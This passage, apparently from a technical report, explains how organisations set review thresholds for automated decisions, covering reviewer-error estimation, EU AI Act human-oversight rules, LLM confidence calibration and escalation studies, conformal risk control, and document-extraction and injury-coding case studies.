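The agency sees only the totals in the last column. A majority vote would give 2,902 matches, about 300 too few. Latent class analysis estimates three unknowns: the share of matches, the rate at which reviewers miss matches and the rate at which they accept non-matches. The four totals add up to 8,000, so they provide three independent pieces of information, just enough to estimate the three unknowns. Two reviewers would provide only two pieces of information, which is too few.

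The results also show how far to trust each pattern of answers. A pair with two votes has a 97% chance of being a match (1,229 out of 1,263). A pair with one vote has a 32% chance, so the agency might send the 957 such pairs to an expert.

The method assumes that, among pairs with the same true status and similar scores, one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. A father and son with the same name and address break this assumption if the date of birth is missing, because all three reviewers may wrongly call them a match. The model would then count the pair as a true match and treat the reviewers' agreement as evidence that they are accurate.

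### What the EU's AI Act requires

Agreement may be even weaker evidence of accuracy when an AI system has already suggested an answer. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, addresses part of this problem in its rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware that they may end up "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how often reviewers approve a wrong output.

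The EU AI Act has a stricter rule for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the two-person check disproportionate. This exception could remove the check from some of the uses in which a mistaken identification does the most harm.

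Unlike ONS's majority vote, this rule requires both reviewers to confirm an identification. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 5% of false identifications and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% of false identifications get through, but the organisation loses 19% of correct ones. That trade-off is probably sensible if a false match could lead to someone's arrest, and less so if the system is used to find a missing child.

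None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

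### Are two reviewers independent if they see the same suggestion?

Two reviewers who work separately can still make the same mistake if both start from the same AI suggestion. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 wrong suggestions and each reviewer misses 100 of them. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, about ten wrong suggestions will get past both. If both miss the same 100, perhaps because those suggestions are the most convincing, the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. The true figure is probably in between, and an organisation can't work it out from how often the reviewers agree, because two reviewers who approve everything will always agree.

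Record linkage has a mild version of this problem. The software in the Indiana study coloured agreeing fields green and disagreeing fields red for every reviewer, and it treated "court" and "ct" in an address as a disagreement. Reviewers who relied on the colours could therefore all reject the same true match.

An organisation can measure the overlap between two reviewers' mistakes by inserting cases with known errors and counting how many both miss. It can reduce the overlap by having at least one reviewer decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. This is easy with invoices, because a clerk can type the total from the image, much as the keyers did for the 2000 US census, and software can then compare the clerk's figure with the AI's. Typing takes longer than clicking "approve", so an organisation might require it only for large payments and audit samples.

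With face recognition, a reviewer could look at several similar faces without knowing which one the system chose. An AI agent's actions are harder to review this way, since nobody can approve a plan to delete 200 files without seeing it. The closest equivalent may be to ask the user beforehand which files to keep and have the software check the agent's proposal against that list.

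## Can an AI system's confidence serve as a match score does?

People can use an AI system's confidence to choose which cases go to a reviewer, provided they have first checked a sample of cases at each level of the score. Agencies treat match weights the same way, so their practice of setting thresholds from clerks' decisions also suits AI systems. But an AI system's confidence deserves much less trust than a match weight. A pair of records that agrees on more fields will usually get a higher weight, even if the probabilities used to calculate it are wrong, whereas some language models are as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

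### Where a model's confidence comes from

The match weight for the two Margarets was 22.4. A clerk who doubts it can see that 13.27 points came from the date of birth and that the postcodes took away 3.32. Nobody can do the same with an AI system's 97% confidence in an invoice total. That number usually comes from one of four sources, and any of them can produce a high number for a wrong answer.

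The confidence score that takes the least computation comes from probabilities a language model already calculates as it writes. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software can average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer or take the lowest. These probabilities measure how predictable the wording was, so a model that mistakenly picks last year's figure from a table may still give it a high probability. In a variant called P(True), software shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability the model gives to "true".

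Software can also ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. This works even when the developer keeps the token probabilities private, but the ratings tend to cluster near the top of the scale. Or it can ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. That takes several times as much computation, and if the model misreads the table the same way every time, its answers will agree even though they are wrong.

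The remaining source is a probe, a small statistical model that uses the language model's internal activity to predict whether the answer is right. To train one, a company needs answers that somebody has already marked right or wrong. It also needs access to the internal activity, so it can use a probe only on a model it runs itself.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) compared all of these except the stated number. Three fairly small models, with 8 to 9 billion parameters, answered about 6,100 questions on company filings, such as how much a figure had changed since the previous year. Wang called an answer confident if all eight repeats matched it. Depending on the model, 15% to 23% of the confident answers were wrong.

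Token probabilities and P(True) were of little use for finding these mistakes. Given one wrong and one right answer from the confident group, the best of them identified the wrong one 55% to 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The probe did so 70% to 77% of the time. This result is weaker than it looks because, in a pilot test, a probe trained on a network with random weights reached about 63% using only surface features of the text.

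Wang also measured the share of all mistakes that reviewers would catch if they checked only the 20% of answers that looked most doubtful.

| Model | P(True) | Token probabilities and P(True) combined | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 38% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 38% | 38% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 38% | 44% |

The probe was clearly better for two of the three models. But Qwen3-8B gets about 300 of every 1,000 questions wrong. Reviewers who checked the 200 answers the probe ranked most doubtful would catch about 135 mistakes, compared with 60 if they chose 200 at random. About 165 of the other 800 answers, or one in five, would still be wrong, which is too many to safely accept those answers without review.

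A probe trained on one set of financial questions also did worse on another set, where token probabilities or P(True) usually did better. A company would therefore probably have to mark new answers and train a new probe for each type of document.

### The same number can mean different things

Stated confidence has been tested the most, and the results vary greatly from task to task. The table shows three results for versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The first two come from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), and the last comes from *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026).

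| Task | Average stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reading values from charts | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Answering questions from financial documents | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| Settling open conjectures in geometry (Sol Ultra version) | 61.7% | 10.3% |

The model was about equally confident on the charts and the documents, but made roughly six times as many mistakes on the documents. A company that had tested it on charts might reasonably accept any answer with a stated confidence of at least 90. On the documents, that rule would have sent none of the 123 answers to a reviewer, though 21 were wrong.

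Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, answered the same document questions. It gave 26 of its 123 answers a confidence below 90. Reviewing those 26 under the same rule would have caught 8 of its 13 mistakes. Even so, its stated confidence wasn't reliable throughout the scale. Answers between 80 and 89 averaged 86, but only 65% were right.

The document test had only 41 questions, each asked three times. Its automatic grader also marked some correct answers wrong because a date or an amount was written differently, so both models were probably somewhat better calibrated than these figures show.

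The conjectures are an extreme case because they were unsolved research problems, and the model had chosen the ones it gave at least a 50% chance of settling. Choosing cases for their high confidence tends to pick out those where the confidence is too high. An acceptance threshold has the same effect, so a company can't assume that a model calibrated on average will be calibrated on the answers the company accepts.

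ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them nearly impossible to answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They scored each model by its average squared error, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and lower is better. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The two best scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer. Larger models usually beat smaller ones from the same generation, but one of Google's newest models came last. This score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

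Calibration shows signs of improving. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points, while the leading models of July were nearly calibrated. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. However, the same model's results on financial documents suggest that good calibration on one task is weak evidence of good calibration on another.

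An organisation can adjust for stated confidence that is consistently too high. If answers at 95 are right 85% of the time and those at 99 are right 99%, it can set the threshold at 99. But no threshold helps if right and wrong answers get the same numbers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found this problem in five of six leading models, on a task that involved guessing an author's age. Within each of the five, confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so the number mostly indicated which model had answered.

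### The thresholds that models use by themselves

Some organisations skip the score and let the AI system decide when to ask a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how eight language models make that decision. The models had to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films somebody would prefer. The researchers knew what people had decided in each case. They also used moral dilemmas about self-driving cars as a side test.

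Each model made a prediction, saw it again, and then chose either to act on it or to escalate it to a person. In most tests, the model also got a hint about how accurate its prediction was likely to be. One hint was that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

The correct rule has one threshold, because the model can only act or escalate. This threshold is the same as the upper one in the cost rule for record linkage. If a mistake costs four times as much as a review, the model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%.

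DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then estimated the threshold each model used without being told the costs. They fitted a line to each model's escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. The last column below gives the cost ratio for which that threshold would be correct.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of a mistake, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
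| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half its predictions even if they were certain to be right. Model size didn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model escalated less. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini might see far fewer cases reach its reviewers and wrongly conclude that the new model was more accurate.

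The researchers also measured each model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy. They removed the hint, recorded how often the model escalated, and found the hinted accuracy at which it had escalated equally often. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition (66%). This method assumes that a model's escalation rate depends on expected accuracy and little else, but several models sometimes escalated more often when the hint gave a higher accuracy.

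GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true figure of 78%, but in individual conditions it was as much as 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too high on toxic comments. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount would correct the estimates for one task and make those for the other worse.

Better prompts helped. The next table shows how often two of the models chose correctly between acting and escalating when a mistake counted as four times as bad as a review.

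| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Even with the best prompt, GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice 13% of the time, although the hint included the accuracy and the model only had to compare that figure with 75%.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, nearly eliminated these mistakes. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost of a mistake, and compare the result with the cost of a review. The fine-tuned model chose correctly in almost every test, including the film task, which wasn't in its training. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84%. When a mistake cost four times as much as a review,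 so that the exact accuracy mattered, the score fell to between 48% and 68%.

The training taught the model to do the arithmetic but not to estimate how often it was right. Somebody has to measure that, as clerks do when they check sample pairs. A few lines of ordinary software can then apply the threshold, and the company can change the threshold without retraining the model.

These models are a weak guide to the best systems of late 2026. Mixtral 8x7B dates from 2023, the two GPT-5 models are small versions of a 2025 model, and the only model the researchers fine-tuned has just 9 billion parameters. Newer models may follow instructions about costs much better, but a company would still have to test the threshold of whichever model it used.

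### Predicting mistakes from several signals

Another approach is to train separate software to predict when the AI system is wrong. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, did this for content moderation, where a language model decides whether posts and videos break a platform's rules. Their predictor combined token probabilities with the model's stated confidence. It also used two answers the model could give, one for missing evidence and one for rules that didn't clearly cover the case. They trained the predictor on cases people had already labelled and chose the escalation threshold using other labelled cases.

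On a set of about 900 text decisions, GPT-4o-mini made 150 mistakes. The best single signal, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers, sent 331 decisions to reviewers, while the combined predictor sent 148. Bachar and colleagues report that this cut costs by 71%, from $132 to $38.

That overstates the saving, because their formula leaves out the cost of each caught mistake and then also subtracts it, which counts the benefit twice. They set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of a mistake, so review saves money only if more than about 64% of the escalated decisions are wrong. Their published accuracy scores imply the following figures.

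| Method | Sent to reviewers | Mistakes among them | Total cost, in mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Best single signal | 331 | 117 (35%) | 245 |
| Combined predictor | 148 | 105 (71%) | 140 |

The combined predictor found nearly as many mistakes as the single signal with less than half the reviewing. But it cost only about 7% less than no review, and the single signal cost far more than no review. If a mistake cost ten times as much as a review, both methods would cost much less than no review.

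On a harder set of videos in 12 languages, the predictor saved nothing for three of the nine models, even by the researchers' own formula. It also needed about 3,500 labelled examples for the text and 800 for the videos. An organisation that already has reviewers can collect such labels from their daily work, but cases the system accepted without review will be missing unless an audit includes them.

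### Confidence from clinicians' past decisions

The closest equivalent to a match weight comes from cancer research. A line of therapy is a numbered stage of a patient's treatment, and researchers need these numbers to compare similar patients. Each time the drugs change, someone has to decide whether a new line has begun. This can be hard to tell from the records, because a patient who stops two drugs and later restarts them may have had a planned break or a relapse.

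Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, had GPT-5-mini make these decisions and clinicians check some of them. Their method ignores what the model says about its own confidence. It groups similar changes of treatment, such as adding a drug or repeating a combination, and counts how often clinicians have overturned the model's decisions in each group:

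chance of a mistake = (decisions overturned + 4 × starting estimate) ÷ (decisions checked + 4)

The starting estimate of the chance of a mistake depends on how consistently clinicians treat that type of change. If they start a new line in 90% of such cases, and the model has started one, the starting estimate is 10%. This estimate has the weight of four checked decisions, so after clinicians have checked 20 similar decisions and overturned five, the chance of a mistake becomes (5 + 0.4) ÷ 24, or 22.5%. The software calculates a patient's overall confidence by multiplying the chances that each decision is right. Clinicians then review the patients with the lowest confidence, and their decisions update the counts.

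Like a match weight, this score depends on observable features and on how often each outcome occurred in earlier cases of the same kind. A clinician who doubts the score can look at those cases.

Oni and colleagues simulated the process with records from 136 patients whom clinicians had already assessed. The aim was to leave no more than 5% of patients with a mistake in their record.

| How the next patients were chosen | Share of patients reviewed to reach 5% |
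|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| Lowest self-reported confidence | 62.2% |
| Lowest confidence based on past decisions | 44.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of the mistakes | 29.8% |

The method needed 28% less review than self-reported confidence and 46% less than random choice. The model's self-reported confidence was at least 8 out of 10 on 96% of its decisions, so it mainly separated patients with many treatments from those with few. The mistakes were concentrated in a few kinds of change. Changes involving high-dose chemotherapy with a stem cell transplant made up 8.7% of decisions and about a third of the mistakes.

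The figures in the table assume that the team stops at the right moment, but a real team can't see how many mistakes remain. If it relied on the method's own estimate, it would typically stop after reviewing 56% of patients, when only 2.1% would still have a mistake. With self-reported confidence, the estimate wouldn't fall below 5% until the team had reviewed 84% of patients, so the method reduces the number reviewed by about a third. These figures come from one simulation, which covers one type of cancer and treats the clinicians' decisions as correct.

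### Setting a threshold on checked cases

An organisation can set the threshold for any of these scores as agencies do, by having reviewers check a random sample from each range of scores. *LoMASA* (2026) describes a sales assistant that works on this principle. The assistant chooses thresholds for a target error rate, passes difficult quotes to a slower model, and sends those still in doubt to a person.

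But a threshold that works in one place may not work in another. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts which drugs doctors in Uganda will prescribe to children with epilepsy. Its confidence depends on how closely the model's answers agree across five different sets of instructions. In tests on two separate collections of clinic records, a threshold of 0.85 accepted 56% of cases in each, but 14% of the accepted predictions differed from the doctor's prescription in one collection and 8% in the other. Rajesh and colleagues say that a clinic would have to choose its threshold before using the system and recheck it as its patients change.

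Conformal risk control is a more formal way to choose the threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proved that it keeps the average error within a chosen limit, whatever the score and however badly calibrated it is. For the invoice reader, the company takes a sample of *n* invoices with known totals and lowers the threshold as far as it can while this still holds:

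(wrong totals accepted in the sample + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ limit

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next invoice is wrong. With 1,999 invoices and a limit of 0.5%, the company can lower the threshold as long as no more than nine wrong totals would be accepted. With fewer than 199 invoices, it couldn't accept anything automatically, because the extra 1 would exceed the limit even if the sample had no errors.

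The limit applies to invoices that are both accepted and wrong, as a share of all invoices. If the system accepts half of them and sends the rest to clerks, a limit of 0.5% allows 1% of the accepted invoices to be wrong. The company can't simply limit the error rate among accepted invoices instead, because the proof requires that a stricter threshold never increase the error. A stricter threshold can raise that rate by removing a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the method can fail badly when this condition doesn't hold. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the proof to some such cases, if adding or removing one example has little effect on the result.

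*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the guarantee is an average over the sample and the new case. An unlucky sample can therefore produce a threshold that is too low. In the example with 1,999 invoices, the true rate would exceed 0.5% for about 46% of samples and roughly 0.79% for one sample in 20. A company that has promised a customer a rate of no more than 0.5% needs a stricter limit or a separate audit.

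The guarantee also doesn't make a bad score useful. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), which applies the method to translating instructions into formal logic, notes that the method supplies neither the score nor any protection against changes in the incoming cases. Suppose an invoice reader gets 5% of totals wrong and its confidence is unrelated to which ones. To keep accepted errors to 0.5% of all invoices, it could accept only about one invoice in ten. If its score ranked every right answer above every wrong one, it could accept more than 95%.

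### When the incoming cases change

Conformal risk control assumes that the sample and the new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) warns that this assumption may not hold in practice. The census match had an advantage because ONS could sample from the pairs it was about to decide. A system that reads invoices has to apply a threshold based on past invoices to those that arrive next month.

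In the audit plan for 100,000 invoices, about 3.2% of those with a new layout were wrong, compared with 0.11% of the others. If several suppliers redesigned their invoices and the share of new layouts rose from 5% to 20%, the overall error rate would rise from 0.26% to about 0.73%, above the company's limit of 0.5%, even with the same software and threshold.

*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) recommends monitoring for such changes and recalculating the threshold when they become too large. Recalculating takes little compute because it involves no training, but it needs recent cases with known answers.

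*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) presents a method for systems that change while in use, such as a hospital's question-answering model that is retrained every week. The method keeps a running tally for each possible threshold. The tally rises when answers above the threshold pass a check and drops when they fail, and the system uses the lowest threshold whose tally is high enough. The guarantee applies at every point in time instead of on average, with a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers. Of the ten methods the paper compares, only this one met its guarantee in every test without refusing to answer.

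The method relies on an automatic check of the answers, such as a rule about safe doses. Most invoice readers have no such check on the total, so a person has to supply the correct answer. Reviewers already do this for every invoice below the threshold, but above it the company has correct answers only for the invoices in its audit sample. When it combines the two groups to set a new threshold, it has to give each audited invoice extra weight, or the doubtful invoices will dominate the calculation.

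## Which documents should go to a reviewer when review is limited?

A record pair needs one decision, but an invoice may have 20 fields, and any of them can be wrong. If each field is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. In a batch of 1,000 invoices, about 200 of the 20,000 fields would be wrong, spread over about 182 invoices. For 99% of invoices to have no errors, each field would have to be right 99.95% of the time.

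*Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) reports that an extraction tool got 94% of fields right. At that rate, if errors were independent, only 29% of invoices with 20 fields would be free of errors.

Errors often cluster, though, because a bad scan spoils several fields at once. If the 200 wrong fields came in groups of five, they would affect only 40 invoices. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, measured this clustering on receipts and forms and found that checking 1,000 fields gave about as much information as checking 500 independent ones. Clustering therefore reduces the number of bad documents but makes the error rate less certain. With a guaranteed error rate of at most 10%, the system could accept 17% of the receipt fields when Gurram treated fields as independent, but only 6% under the more realistic assumption that whole receipts are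 the independent units.

### Routing by field, by document or by critical field

If the system routes by field, reviewers check only the doubtful values on each page. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, tested this for OCBC, a bank in Singapore. Their software scores a field by how legible the print is, whether the value is where similar documents have it, and whether a second AI model reads the same value. With a target of at most 10% errors among accepted fields, it accepted 49% to 72% of fields, depending on the type of document. Using the models' stated confidence instead, it could accept at most 7% of fields.

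These figures look less impressive for whole documents. The real invoices in the test had about ten fields each, and the software accepted about half of them. If one accepted field in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, 41% of invoices have at least one wrong value that nobody checks. With a 5% error target, the software accepted only 28% of the fields. A person would also have to open nearly every invoice, because nearly all would have at least one doubtful field. Routing by field reduces reading time, but this saves little if most of the work is opening the document and finding the right place.

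The alternative is to route the whole document by its least confident field. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for land registers in Bangladesh. The model drafts each record, and a page gets a quick check if every field has a confidence of at least 0.99 and a full review otherwise. The confidence comes from token probabilities, which were poor at finding wrong answers about company filings but work well for finding misread digits.

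On index pages, the model got 95.0% of record numbers and 90.9% of plot lists right, and it got both right on 86.8% of pages. The rule sent 52.8% of pages to the quick check, and 99.3% of those were fully correct, though the share was below 99% in five of the 15 villages.

In a small timing study, operators who checked drafts were 3.3 times as fast as typists on quick-check pages and 2.9 times as fast on full-review pages. Most of the gain on these pages evidently came from having a draft rather than from routing. The difference between quick-check and full-review pages was greater for longer records, at 4.7 times as fast against 1.9.

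One difficult field can make this rule useless. The longer records include the owners' names and addresses, about 150 characters of handwriting, and the model was confident about that field on only 0.6% of pages. Because the rule covers every field, nearly all of these records get a full review. If it covered only the numeric fields, 51.1% of pages would get a quick check instead. In the timing study, operators always checked the owners' details in full, and the rule determined how they checked the rest. Fields whose values the office already has don't need to be read. The system takes the village and district from a catalogue of registers, which raised the share of fully correct index pages from 7.6% to 86.8%.

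A company can also choose which documents to review based on their most important fields. If an invoice has 20 fields, four of them critical, and each of the 20 is right 99% of the time, about 39 invoices in 1,000 have an error in a critical field, while 182 have an error in any field. Which fields are critical depends on how the document will be used. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, points out that a date may matter little in a search index but a great deal if it sets a filing deadline.

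To decide when to check a field, Lonkar uses the same cost rule as for the invoice totals in the introduction, but subtracts *r*, the chance that the field is still wrong after review. With *q* as the chance that the field is right, *c* as the cost of a review and *L* as the cost of an error, review is worthwhile when

*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*

Suppose checking a field costs 10p and leaves 1% of fields wrong. With invented error costs, the thresholds are:

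| Field | Cost of an error | Review if confidence is below |
|---|---|---|
| Item description | £0.50 | 0.79 |
| Invoice total | £20 | 0.985 |
| Bank account number | £2,000 | 0.990 |

An error in the account number costs 100 times as much as one in the total, but the review threshold is nearly the same for both, because a reviewer who leaves 1% of fields wrong can't improve on a system that is already 99% accurate. The company needs a better check for the account number, such as comparing it with the one on file for that supplier.

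### How the US Bureau of Labor Statistics codes injury reports

Statistical agencies face a similar problem when they turn free text into codes, a task closer to document AI than record linkage is. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects about 300,000 reports of workplace injuries a year from employers. Each report gets up to six codes, covering the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event, and its main and secondary sources. Measure's *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives* estimates that the initial coding took staff 25,000 hours a year, or about five minutes a report. Simple rules were not much help. In 2011, for example, more than 80% of the janitors and cleaners had job titles that contained neither "janitor" nor "cleaner".

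Since 2014, a model trained on past reports has assigned a code whenever its confidence exceeds a threshold, and people have assigned the rest, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*. The table uses figures from the Bureau's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025), and the last column is a simple average across the six types of code.

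| Survey year | Occupation codes assigned by machine | Event codes assigned by machine | All six types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 4% |
| 2016 | 75% | 14% | 42% |
| 2018 | 86% | 59% | 68% |
| 2019 | 90% | 73% | 85% |
| 2020 | 65% | 66% | 66% |
| 2022 | 83% | 93% | 92% |
| 2023 | 89% | 81% | 81% |

The two drops have different causes. In 2020, staff hand-coded every report that mentioned "covid" or "corona" because the disease was new and common, rather than relying on the model's confidence to identify unfamiliar cases. In 2023, the Bureau adopted a new version of its injury codes, and some of the old training examples couldn't be converted cleanly to the new codes.

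To choose the threshold, the Bureau needed to know how accurate both the model and its staff were. Experts in three regions independently recoded 1,000 reports, and the national office settled their disagreements. Measure reports in *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* that staff then tested each possible threshold by combining the machine's codes above it with the human codes below it and comparing the result with the experts' answers. The staff looked for the threshold with the best overall quality. This is Lonkar's rule with the cost of review set to zero, so the machine decides wherever it is more accurate than a person.

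*Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) compared a neural network with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' manual coding process, which included later reviews and automatic consistency checks.

| Code | Manual process correct | Neural network correct |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 78.6% |
| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 69.8% |
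| Source | 62.8% | 75.8% |
| Secondary source | 79.4% | 85.0% |

On average, the network made 39% fewer errors. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, since the experts agreed with each other only 70.4% of the time. For example, the job title "firefighter/paramedic" fits two codes equally well.

If errors in the six codes were independent, the network would get all six right on only about 30% of reports, and the manual process on 12%. The Bureau can work with figures like that because it mostly publishes counts, such as the number of back injuries among nurses, and a wrong source code doesn't affect that count. It can therefore treat each code as a separate decision. An accounts department that pays a whole invoice at once has less freedom to do so, and couldn't work with such figures.

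### When no threshold is good enough

The Bureau's method looks for the most accurate mix of human and machine, but a company with few reviewers may not be able to afford that mix. Lonkar sets this out as a problem with constraints. The company chooses the threshold that minimises the sum of three things:

- losses from errors in the documents it accepts automatically
- losses from errors that remain after review
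- the cost of review, with a weight for how much the company cares about it

The threshold must also keep the share of documents sent to review within the reviewers' capacity, and the error rate for each type of critical field below a limit. Lonkar checks the upper confidence limit of the error rate instead of the measured rate, so a small test with no errors isn't enough to pass.

Suppose reviewers can handle 20% of invoices, and the company tolerates wrong totals on at most 0.5% of the invoices it accepts automatically. A test gives these invented results:

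| Threshold | Sent to review | Upper limit on wrong totals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8% | 1.4% |
| 0.95 | 15% | 0.8% |
| 0.98 | 28% | 0.4% |

The two lower thresholds let through too many errors, and the highest needs too many reviewers. Lonkar concludes that the system doesn't qualify for automatic processing, and that the company must not relax the limits after seeing the results. Similarly, ONS planned to search by hand for every unmatched record if presearch missed too many matches.

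This still leaves the company with five times as many invoices as its reviewers can check. It could hire more people, pay some suppliers late, or let the system process only simple invoices from familiar suppliers. Lonkar allows for the last option, which he calls restricted automation. His theoretical paper has no data from a working system, so it can't show how often no threshold would work for a real company.

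### The riskiest case may not be the best one to review

So far, the least certain cases have gone to reviewers first. This makes sense if reviewers can correct any error, but a person may be no better than the software at reading a total under a coffee stain. Reviewing a different invoice instead might correct a clear misprint, even if the software's output for that invoice is less likely to be wrong.

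Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking cases by

review value = chance of an error × chance of correcting it × harm ÷ cost of review

The test used 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half the answers were wrong because the researchers had inserted errors such as altered numbers, reversed directions and overstated conclusions. If reviewers could check only 20% of the answers, or 144, even a perfect ranking would leave 216 of the 360 wrong answers (60%) unreviewed.

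| Ranking | Wrong answers not reviewed | Wrong answers not corrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.0% | 91.1% | 32 |
| Highest risk | 60.5% | 88.1% | 43 |
| Highest review value | 60.0% | 71.6% | 102 |
| Most corrections possible | 60.0% | 60.0% | 144 |

The two main rankings, by risk and by review value, were almost equally good at finding wrong answers, and nearly everything they sent to review was wrong. But ranking by review value led to more than twice as many corrections as ranking by risk. Ranking by risk led to only about 11 more corrections than choosing at random, because it used most of its reviews on errors that nobody could correct from the available evidence.

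But ranking by review value favoured altered numbers, which are easy to fix, and never selected an answer that overstated the scope of a finding. When Park and colleagues weighted the errors by severity, the share left unreviewed rose from 55% to 67%.

This is weak evidence about real reviewers, because none took part. Park and colleagues decided by rule which types of error were correctable, and manually set the chances of correction used in the ranking. When they raised the figures behind those chances by 0.2, the advantage disappeared. Their main measure also leaves out the benefit of stopping a wrong answer that the reviewer can't correct. In an accounts department, stopping a wrong payment may be worth nearly as much as correcting it.

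### When cases have to wait

ONS had a fixed set of records and a deadline, so it could choose its thresholds before the clerks started. Invoices keep arriving, and each one sent to a reviewer makes later ones wait longer. The best threshold therefore depends on how many invoices are already waiting for review.

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) work out the best policy for this situation. The cost of deferring a case is the cost of the review plus the cost of all the extra waiting it causes, for that case and later ones. The system applies the usual cost rule with this total in place of the cost of the review alone.

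As the queue grows, deferring costs more, so the threshold falls. Suppose a review costs £1, an error costs £20, each invoice costs 20p for every hour it waits, and the reviewer handles ten invoices an hour.

| Invoices already waiting | Expected wait | Cost of deferring | Review if confidence is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost none | £1 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 10 hours | £3 | 0.85 |
| 200 | 20 hours | £5 | 0.75 |

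This simplified calculation counts only the new invoice's own wait. Counting the delay to later invoices would lower the thresholds further.

Saketos and colleagues tested a policy of this kind on mathematics and medical questions, with simulated experts who always gave the right answer. When the experts were slow, it generally did much better than policies that ignored the queue, but watching the queue gave no advantage when the experts could answer every case immediately.

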